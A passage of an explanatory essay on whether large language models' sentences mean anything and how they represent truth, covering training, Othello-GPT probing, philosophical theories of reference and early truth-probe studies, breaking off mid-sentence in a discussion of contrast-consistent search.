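# Truth, Propositional Meaning and Multiple Perspectives in Large Language Models

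## What a language model does when it states something

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people now ask them questions they would once have asked a doctor or looked up in an encyclopedia. The models answer in ordinary declarative sentences. How far anyone should rely on these answers depends on what the sentences mean, whether anything inside the model tracks their truth, how confident the model is and whose opinion it is passing on. Philosophers have long argued about meaning, truth and belief in people. Researchers can partly test some of those arguments on language models, because they can read and alter a model's internal state.

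### Predicting text, then answering questions

Give a model the words "The Earth orbits the" and it returns a probability for every entry in a fixed vocabulary. The entries are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. "Sun" comes out high and "banana" close to zero. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until there is a whole answer. At each step the model computes

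P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given everything before it.

To predict the next token, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds some information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The vector for the second "the" in the example starts out much like the vector for any other "the", but by the last layer it holds enough information from "Earth" and "orbits" for the model to favour "Sun". Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish the model's weights, the lasting numbers set by training, from its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes a particular text.

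Training begins with random weights, so the first predictions are no better than chance. An algorithm runs the model over existing text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Training on up to trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text very well but follows instructions badly. Given the question "Does the Earth orbit the Sun?", a base model may continue with "Yes" or with four more quiz questions, because a lot of text containing such a question continues with more of them.

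In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, usually by training it further on example answers and then on ratings. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three stages. First, people rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjust the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Other methods use ratings from AI systems, or rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs.

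Training favours truth mostly indirectly. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, pretraining pushes the model toward plausible continuations, so a popular error can be as good a target as a fact. In post-training, raters may favour honest answers, but they can only reward what looks true to them.

### Sentences and propositions

A sentence is a string of words in some language. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it has a truth value, true or false. King's *Structured Propositions* gives the standard reason for distinguishing the two. A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" use different sentences but express the same proposition.

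According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005), philosophers use the word "proposition" for the primary bearers of truth value, the objects of belief, what that-clauses refer to and the meanings of sentences, and it is doubtful that one kind of thing can fill all four roles. David Lewis suspected that the notion was a jumble. Little in the debate about language models depends on resolving this, so it is enough here to treat a proposition as something true or false that different wordings can share.

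"The Earth orbits the Sun", "Our planet goes round the Sun" and "La Terre tourne autour du Soleil" express the same true proposition. "The Earth does not orbit the Sun" expresses a different, false one, although it shares nearly all its words with the first sentence. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing, which is a difficulty for a system that learns from wording.

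Conversely, one wording can serve many purposes. An astronomy teacher who says "The Earth orbits the Sun" asserts it, meaning she puts the proposition forward as true. A historian may quote the same sentence as the doctrine that got Galileo into trouble. A novelist may give it to a character who is lying about what he thinks, and a grammar book may print it to illustrate a transitive verb. In an example on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, Mary uses "Whales are fish" to say that whales are fish, but with a certain tone of voice she could use it to convey that John knows little about whales.

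Language models use language in all these ways, often within one conversation. An assistant asked to answer as Aristotle may write "The Earth rests at the centre of the cosmos". The proposition is false, but the answer is accurate as a report of what Aristotle held. A reader who marks it wrong has mistaken the role-play for an assertion.

### Five questions about one answer

Suppose a user asks whether the Earth moves, and an assistant replies "The Earth orbits the Sun". The reply raises at least five questions.

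1. **Does the sentence mean something?** "The Sun orbits the Earth" is false and perfectly meaningful, so this is a separate matter from truth. The dispute is over whether words from a system that has learned only from text have meaning of their own, or only the meaning that readers bring.
2. **Does the model internally mark it as true?** This concerns activations. They might differ in some regular way between true and false statements, and researchers look for such a difference with truth probes, simple classifiers that they train on those activations.
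3. **Does the model believe it?** An internal mark would not be enough on most accounts. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act.
4. **How probable does the model take it to be?** A probability of 0.95 for the token "Sun" is a prediction about text, which is different from a credence, a degree of belief in the proposition. After "Aristotle placed at the centre of the cosmos the", a good model gives "Earth" a high probability.
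5. **Whose view is it giving?** It may be the assistant's default answer, a scientific consensus, the user's own opinion handed back, or Aristotle's.

The answers can differ. In the Aristotle case, the sentence is meaningful and expresses Aristotle's view, but the model's activations could still mark the claim as false. The text alone doesn't show whether they do.

It would be too quick to answer "no" to the second and third questions just because of how developers trained the model, or "yes" just because the model gives good answers.

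### What a training objective leaves open

The most common dismissal of language models is probably "it only predicts the next word". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the inference behind it the redescription fallacy. People who make this inference start from the fact that developers train language models to minimise error in next-token prediction. They infer that predicting tokens is all the models do, and from this that the models cannot reason, represent facts, or have whatever ability is in question.

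Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in this argument. It ignores post-training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake seems more serious, because the argument would still fail if a critic applied it only to base models, which have had no post-training. A network can reach a low prediction error through many different internal processes, and the objective does not determine which one it uses. For example, a network could continue a table of planetary positions by recalling a stored copy or by calculating the orbits.

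*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* named the fallacy earlier, in a broader form that covers any dismissal by low-level description. A piano produces harmony even though it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and brains think even though their activity is a collection of neural firings. The paper allows that such an argument can be sound if it adds evidence that a system fitting the description *cannot* carry out the process in question. Such evidence exists for some tasks. Millière and Buckner mention proofs from complexity theory about what the transformer, the standard design for language models, can compute under various constraints. But the statement that a model predicts tokens does not provide that evidence by itself.

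### What a good score leaves open

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability the task is supposed to test. Millière and Buckner treat performance as defeasible evidence of competence. A model may do well only because the test questions were in its training text, or because a shallow pattern happens to match the right answers. For example, a model that writes "The keys are here" may have matched the verb to the subject or merely to the nearest noun. Linguists therefore prefer to test "The keys to the cabinet", where a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will write "is" instead of "are". A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

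A model can predict legal moves in a game almost perfectly without any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A move is legal if its column still has room. A "model" that always gives each column a probability of one seventh predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, so it would appear to have nearly mastered the game if it were tested on legality alone.

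Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has fully recovered the rules if it predicts next tokens exactly, allowing every legal continuation and excluding every illegal one. A model whose predictions are only nearly exact may not have recovered them, because two different positions can permit the same moves for many turns. Testing whether the model distinguishes such positions therefore requires checking its predictions many moves ahead.

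### Reading a network and editing it: Othello-GPT

If neither the training objective nor the score shows what a model has learned, the remaining option is to examine its internal workings. The standard example is a small model that plays Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the contents of a square depend on the whole history of the game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. Each move was one of 60 possible tokens. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board.

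On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible first moves and retrained the network without any game that opened with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes, which are small separate classifiers. To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, and label each record with the fact they care about. The probe learns to predict the label from the activations alone. Here the label was whether a square was black, white or empty. On held-out positions, the best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. Probes on the same layer of an untrained network were wrong 26.2% of the time.

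Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might contain only the list of moves, and that the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from those moves. This was a real possibility, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes, because Li and colleagues' successful probes were nonlinear two-layer networks that could do some computation of their own. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, had never got below a 20% error rate.

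*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced the problem to the labels. The network represents the pieces on the board as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black and white. With those labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which is too simple to play out a game of Othello, so it is much harder to argue that the probe, rather than the network, works out the state of the board.

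However, a probe shows only that the network contains the information, which it might never use. Researchers therefore use causal interventions, changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. Li and colleagues gave the network a partial game, chose one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of that square changed, say from white to black. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game could have led to those boards, so memorized continuations cannot explain the result. Nanda and colleagues later got the same effect with a simpler edit,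 adding one vector at each layer, and averaged 0.10 errors.

Millière and Buckner tie probes and interventions to two conditions that philosophers commonly place on representation. An internal state must carry information about something, which a probe can test, and the system must use that information, which takes an intervention to test. Othello-GPT clearly meets both conditions. It was trained only to predict, with no post-training, so it is a counterexample to the idea that a network trained this way can only store patterns of tokens.

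How much of the game it has learned is less clear. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read. Editing this internal board still changes the network's moves late in the game, so it seems to use the board alongside some shortcuts that take less computation. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves and found that it rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% above, which counts only the most likely move.

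A probe can also read a network's current state accurately even when the network's model of the whole domain is inconsistent. Vafa and colleagues trained three networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The researchers then tested whether each network accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The street map reconstructed from one network's routes had streets running in impossible directions. Adding random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map distorted the reconstructed map far less. The researchers also forced detours by replacing 10% of turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest.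 For the network trained on shortest paths, this reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 6%.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same stricter tests. A second version, which Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games, usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as it was forced off its usual lines of play. The two versions had performed similarly on the older measures. Random games reach a wide range of possible positions, while experts keep to the small share that good play produces. Ordinary writing is presumably closer to expert games in this respect, so the cleanest results from Othello-GPT may make models trained on human text look better than they are.

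## Whether a model's sentences mean anything

Othello-GPT recovered the state of a board from a list of moves. That is knowledge of a structure, but it leaves open whether the network's tokens are *about* discs and squares. The same question arises when a model writes "The Earth orbits the Sun". If an astronomer wrote the sentence, its words would refer to a planet and a star. They may still do so when a model writes it, or readers may supply the meaning themselves.

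The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described an early version of this difficulty, now called the grounding problem, in 1990. As Millière and Buckner explain it, someone who tries to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone goes from symbols to more symbols and never reaches the things they stand for. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue from a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages along an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk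 well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with congratulations like those it has seen before. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the messages.

The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion.

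1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, above all what speakers intend to communicate.
2. A model trained only on text receives only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of one side of it.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intention. The training text contains an enormous number of expressions but no intentions.

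The prediction in the bear scene now looks wrong, since current chatbots give usable answers about sticks, bears and unfamiliar gadgets. A defender can reply that these models were trained on far more than two people's messages. In any case, the conclusion doesn't depend on the prediction. Bender and Koller already held that the octopus's small talk succeeds because the islander makes sense of it, and they could say the same about good advice on bears.

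The premise about learning a relation from one side is less secure than it looks. What people write depends partly on how the world is, so text carries information about the world, much as the Othello moves carried information about the board. But something still seems to be missing. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine a language called English\*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with exactly the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. The text alone could not determine which of the two languages the model was learning.

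Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only about what a model can learn. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that whether the model's words refer is a separate question. To conclude that a model's sentences are meaningless, a critic must also assume that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has learned what they mean. Most of the replies reject this assumption.

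### Words with a history

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen introduce it by comparing ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, a logic student who sends the same words in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has made a claim about Peano, even though the claim is false because Gödel proved this.

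Luke knows almost nothing about Peano. He has read only one sentence about him, which was false, and his one substantial belief about Peano is actually true of somebody else. If he can still refer to Peano, then referring to something does not require knowing about it, having experienced it or being able to recognise it. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, Aristotle was wrong about where the Earth is and whether it moves, but he was still talking about the Earth.

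Putnam's Twin Earth example supports the same view. Suppose a distant planet is just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but their words refer to different liquids because each word has a history of use with a different liquid. An externalist should therefore find the English* case unsurprising. Two models with identical weights could produce words that refer to different things, just as two people with identical beliefs can.

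On this view, the premise that models receive only form is misleading, because the strings they train on have histories of human use. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that if a model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, its word "Peano" refers to him. They admit that they have no decisive argument that models belong to such a community. To make the idea plausible, they describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through a screen of text. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would say that he can refer to Peano. But readers may count Izzy as a speaker more because he is a human being who wants to get out than because of anything he learned from text.

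Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history generally grounds its reference. He draws on work on contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing is the case *rather than* another. The history of "water" could explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything at all. If so, Twin Earth supports the claim about models less than it seems to.

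### Whether passing on a name takes an intention

Kripke added the condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. Millière and Buckner, who credit Ostertag with pressing this condition as a problem for language models, find it unclear whether the models can form such intentions.

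Whether a model's words refer depends largely on what kind of intention reference requires. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but he fails, so an intention of that kind cannot be what fixes reference. Mandelkern and Linzen find it more plausible that reference requires only an implicit intention to use a word as one's community uses it. Small children can have this intention without any idea of what reference is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have it.

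Others argue that a model can refer without this intention. Koch (2025), as Millière and Buckner report, argues that the model's design can take its place. Kripke's condition is meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and Koch thinks a system built to reproduce the patterns of its training text does that anyway, at least for proper names and words for natural kinds such as "water". *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's claim that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but still allows that the model's outputs can have meaning and truth value. In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), Pepp drops Kripke's condition altogether. She argues, in a paper Millière and Buckner also summarise, that mechanical repetition can pass reference on, and she supports this with cases of involuntary reference and with children's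 speech. Borg (2025) argues that a model's words have their standard content in the language because the model defers to the linguistic community. She denies that the model has original intentionality, that is, states that are about things in their own right.

The aardvark example shows that an intention to rename something can break a chain, but not that every link needs an intention to hold. Without that requirement, a parrot's "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon. That may be acceptable if the word refers but the parrot does not, a distinction that Mandelkern and Linzen also draw for models.

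Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that theories of reference designed for humans need to be adapted for machines. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the same general issue of whether the human kind of involvement with the world is necessary for reference or only one way to achieve it. Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share a name, so if a famous boxer dominates the training text for "Muhammad", a model's statement about the credit score of a customer called Muhammad would refer to the boxer. This is a serious problem for a rule based only on training, but a rule that also counted the current conversation as a source could pick out the customer.

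### Borrowed meaning and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call their view bibliotechnism: language models are cultural technologies, and their outputs inherit meaning from the human text behind them. Similarly, a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is as meaningful as the original, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Since models mostly write new sentences, copying alone can't explain how their outputs inherit meaning. They therefore add that models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language.

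Hattiangadi and Schoubye designed the English* case as an objection to this. If the meanings changed but the statistics didn't, the outputs would stay the same, so they conclude that a model is sensitive to the statistics and not to intelligibility. They also pose a dilemma. If a string is intelligible whenever a reader can assign it a meaning, every string is intelligible in some possible language. If the reader has to work out what the producer meant, a model without intentions leaves no intended meaning to work out.

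The dilemma seems to overlook the possibility that people can understand a sentence by the conventions of actual English alone. For example, a station computer may join recorded words into "The train to Leeds is late", a sentence that nobody ever recorded whole, and passengers understand it without having to guess what the computer meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the people who built the system had the relevant intentions, but then the developers of a language model might supply some of those intentions too.

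New names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Models appear able to coin names for things, including parts of pictures they have just drawn out of keyboard characters. Suppose a model draws a creature and calls its tail "the flonk". No earlier text used "flonk" for that tail, so there is no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most tractable way to explain its behaviour. On this view, a model could intend to name the tail. This solves the problem, but much of the appeal of bibliotechnism was that it did not need models to have attitudes. Pepp suggests a more primitive capacity to have a particular object in mind, which comes before language and falls short of full belief or intention.

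### Meaning from the connections between words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that words need a connection to something outside language to have meaning. They rely on conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts and inferences. Knowing what "planet" means is roughly knowing that planets orbit stars, that the Earth is a planet, and that moons orbit planets. Piantadosi and Hill observe that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without any clear referent in the world. Because people use their concepts when they write, text is rich evidence of how those concepts relate to one another, and a model can learn these relations from text alone.

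The examples show that some meaningful expressions lack a referent, but this doesn't establish that "Sun" could mean what it does without any connection to the Sun. Twin Earth also makes that claim harder to defend, since people on the two planets make the same inferences with "water" but refer to different liquids.

Holism is another difficulty, because if the whole network determines each meaning, any change in the network could change every meaning. When astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006, the role of "planet" changed somewhat, and so did the role of every word connected with it. Strict holism implies that "The Earth orbits the Sun" changed its meaning that year, and that two versions of a chatbot would never mean quite the same thing by it.

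Conceptual roles also don't easily determine truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate this with "and", whose role is given by two rules: from A and B, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either part. A model that follows these rules perfectly has the same structure as an electrical AND gate, which has high and low voltage in place of true and false and doesn't express anything. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if what fills the places of A and B can be true or false. This is a good objection to conceptual role as a complete theory of meaning. It has less force if words like "Earth" and "Sun" get their reference from their history, and conceptual role only has to account for words like "and" and "not".

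### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves argue that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, believes it is a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about that and to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention fixes what "bat" means here. They then extend the point beyond ambiguous words, arguing that any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker always has to latch on to one set of conventions. This doesn't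 require conscious thought. An implicit intention, in their sense, is a matter of how a speaker's internal concepts explain what she says.

The example is more convincing than the generalisation drawn from it. Sita's intention determines which of two existing English meanings "bat" has, but it doesn't follow that the word had no meaning until she intended one. Borg's appeal to the community is meant to account for the meanings a word already has.

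The case against models having the intentions rests on how they work. Software splits text into tokens without regard to meaning. "Bat" receives the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the equipment. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its vectors as encoding language. Since developers train models to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have would be about tokens.

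Some of this is wrong or hasty. A model starts with one vector for "bat", but attention soon produces different vectors for the word in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. Inferring that any beliefs a model has are about tokens because it was trained on tokens is the redescription fallacy again. And if an implicit intention consists of internal representations that explain what a speaker says, researchers can look for one with probes and interventions. The best remaining objection is that a vector which distinguishes the two uses of "bat" may track uses of the word and have nothing to do with animals. This is the grounding problem, to which externalists have a disputed answer.

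Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the outputs *seem* meaningful. They attribute this to what they call ersatz meaning, in which readers in effect pretend that a competent English speaker wrote the text. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model mentions bats, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that is the only reading that makes the answer relevant and likely to be informative. On this account, there is no fact about what the model's word meant, but the pretence is often worthwhile because it leads people to true beliefs.

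### Words without propositions

In *Language Without Propositions*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Mácha (2026) accepts that language models represent the meanings of words but says they do not represent propositions. He thinks this is the main reason they hallucinate, or present plausible falsehoods as fact. He argues that a system can avoid falsehood only if it represents truth, that truth belongs to propositions, and that language models represent meaning at the level of tokens.

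He separates this from what he calls the truth source problem, that neither the training text nor users' prompts reliably mark what is true. He argues that a model trained only on truths would escape that problem but could still combine familiar words into a false sentence. For the same reason, he thinks grounding each word in the world would not help much. "The Sun orbits the Earth" is false even if both names refer successfully. That is correct, but it is not an objection to theories of reference, which have to allow for false sentences.

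Mácha's most concrete evidence comes from attempts to correct single facts. He reports that De Cao and colleagues (2021) edited a model to give "Windhoek" instead of "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. Afterwards, the model gave a lower probability to "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. Mácha concludes that models have no dedicated place to store a fact, and he proposes building simple propositions into their basic vectors.

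The experiment shows that facts are not stored separately, but the model could still represent them. Othello-GPT had no dedicated slot for each square, yet a linear probe could read the board from its activations, and editing those activations could change the board they represented. The philosopher David Chalmers looks for propositions in a model's middle layers. Mácha also objects to this, saying that post-training creates this level of representation, but a base model already has all its layers, and pretraining shapes them.

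Another of Mácha's arguments comes from Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret a speaker only by assuming that most of what they say is coherent and true. Mácha thinks models hallucinate too often for anyone to make this assumption about them. He gives no overall rate, though, and the assumption can hold even if a speaker makes many errors. Chalmers replies that people also give many wrong answers, and that models are consistently right on many subjects. Hallucination also has statistical explanations that do not depend on models lacking propositions.

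### What images, tools and training for accuracy change

Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that giving a model a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the grounding problem. As Millière and Buckner set out the argument, a model's states already carry information about the world, because the world shaped the text. The states also need the *function* of carrying that information. Suppose flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a certain state in a frog's brain. Unless something settles what is supposed to trigger the state, its response to a bee can't count as a mistake, because the state might mean "fly or bee". Evolution can set such a standard for frogs, and training might set one for models.

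Training a model to predict the next token seems to give its internal states only the function of tracking text. Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences is different because it selects states partly for helping to produce factually accurate answers. They add that pretraining alone can sometimes do this indirectly. But raters can only judge whether an answer looks accurate to them, so the states might instead acquire the function of tracking raters' opinions. Automatic checks avoid this problem where they exist.

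How much images, tools and corrective training matter depends on the theory of meaning. Bender and Koller's argument is about training on text alone, so it does not directly apply to assistants that also take in photographs or use tools. For externalists, images change little about words that already have a history, but they let a model name an object it has received a picture of. Images and tools matter more to conceptual role theorists, because Ned Block's original version of the theory required concepts to mediate between sensory input and action, and images and tools supply something like both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably not change their view, since images also reach the network as vectors that do not indicate what they encode. Mácha regards corrective training as part of the problem, because correcting one fact can disturb others.

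### One sentence on each theory

Suppose a model writes "The Earth orbits the Sun". If Bender and Koller are right and the model has trained only on text, it has not learned what the sentence means, although an English reader will understand it. For an externalist who counts the model as part of the linguistic community, "Earth" and "Sun" refer to the planet and the star, and the sentence expresses the same true proposition as it would if an astronomer wrote it. Bibliotechnism gives the same result, because it holds that the model's sentence inherits its meaning from human-written text. On either view, "The Earth does not orbit the Sun" would be false, whether or not anything in the model registers the difference.

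A conceptual role theorist will say that the sentence is meaningful because of how the model connects "Earth" and "Sun" with "planet", "gravity" and "year", but must still explain what makes it true. Mollo and Millière's theory supports a firmer answer for an assistant trained for accuracy than for a base model. Mácha would accept that the words are meaningful but deny that the model represents the proposition they together express. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about whether "the Sun" refers to the star or the British newspaper, and that readers choose the star because it makes the sentence useful to them.

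Externalism seems the most promising of these as an account of what the words mean, mainly because it requires no more of a model than of Luke, but it explains very little about what the model itself understands. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a reader can interpret the sentence and call it true on that interpretation. Researchers can therefore label sentences as true or false and look for a corresponding difference inside a model without first settling what meaning is.

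## How models represent the difference between true and false

Telling true from false may help a language model predict words, which is a reason to look for a representation of the difference. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) make this argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, where they compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit. She still has beliefs about the firms she invests in, because those beliefs help her make money. Similarly, a model that has to continue an encyclopedia article might predict better if it kept track of the facts. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model cannot be sensitive to truth because it only estimates which words are likely to follow which, but this is another instance of the redescription fallacy.

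This argument shows only that a predictor could track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann cite work on environments where accurate beliefs give an organism no advantage, and on others where an organism does better without forming beliefs at all. They conclude that whether a predictor does track truth is largely an empirical question.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe a more specific way in which learning to predict text could lead a model to distinguish true from false statements. Suppose true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A document that claims the Sun orbits the Earth is then likely to contain other errors, and a model that detects the first error can predict the rest of the document better. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property.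 It memorised individual facts within a few steps, but learned to separate true from false statements only much later, which lowered its prediction error. They also report that experiments with pretrained language models fit this pattern.

But a model could get much of the same benefit from tracking something close to truth, such as what people commonly write. Nearly everyone who writes about the subject correctly says that the Earth orbits the Sun, but what people commonly write is sometimes false. Levinstein and Herrmann found a popular mistake, the claim that humans have five senses, in a dataset that other researchers had used to test for truth. If the labels in a dataset repeat common errors, a test that detects common belief will score better than one that detects truth. Researchers can add popular misconceptions with correct labels, but only if they know the correct labels themselves.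 Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that anyone could rule out every alternative to truth this way, since the alternatives also include "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community".

### Building a truth probe

Researchers build a truth probe the same way as the Othello probes, but they use simple statements labelled "true" or "false". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) mostly used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that the true and false sentences differ in little else. For each statement, researchers usually record the activations at one layer over the last word or the full stop, because information in these models flows only forward and the vector for an earlier word cannot reflect the words after it. They then fit a classifier to the recorded vectors and test it on statements about topics it has not seen.

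Each recorded vector **x** contains thousands of numbers. A logistic regression probe learns a list of weights **w** and computes σ(**w**·**x**), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights until the result is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. A simpler method takes the average vector of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average vector of the false ones, μ⁻:

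θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(**x**) = σ(θ·**x**).

Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means to logistic regression because logistic regression can tilt its direction away from the one that represents truth to avoid interference from an unrelated feature. Researchers call a direction found by either method a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose where to read the activations. They gave the model a few labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the prediction moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The prediction moved when they replaced the activations over the city name, over the statement's last word and full stop, or at the end of the prompt. The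 statement's last word and full stop are the same in both prompts, so the model seems to gather information about the whole sentence there.

Many of these studies report a probe's success as an AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but gives the false statements higher scores.

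### Early probes and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an influential early probe in 2023, using a small neural network as the classifier. Their 6,084 statements covered six subjects, including animals, chemical elements and inventions. They trained the probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, and it did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the subject and layer.

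Levinstein and Herrmann then tested negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on affirmative sentences scored 81% to 83% on the original science statements but only 37% to 41% on the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

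So the probes had learned something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be close association, such as that between "Earth" and "Sun", which is the same whether or not the sentence contains "not". The probability of the text follows a similar pattern. For statements about where cities are, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to the statement. The correlation was −0.63 for the negated versions and −0.89 for negated statements about translations from Spanish. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country with the highest probability was "France". A probe that works on both affirmative and negated sentences therefore can't be measuring only the probability of the text.

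Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find truth without using labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from pairs of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If a model represents one of them as true, it ought to represent the other as false. They therefore trained a probe p to minimise

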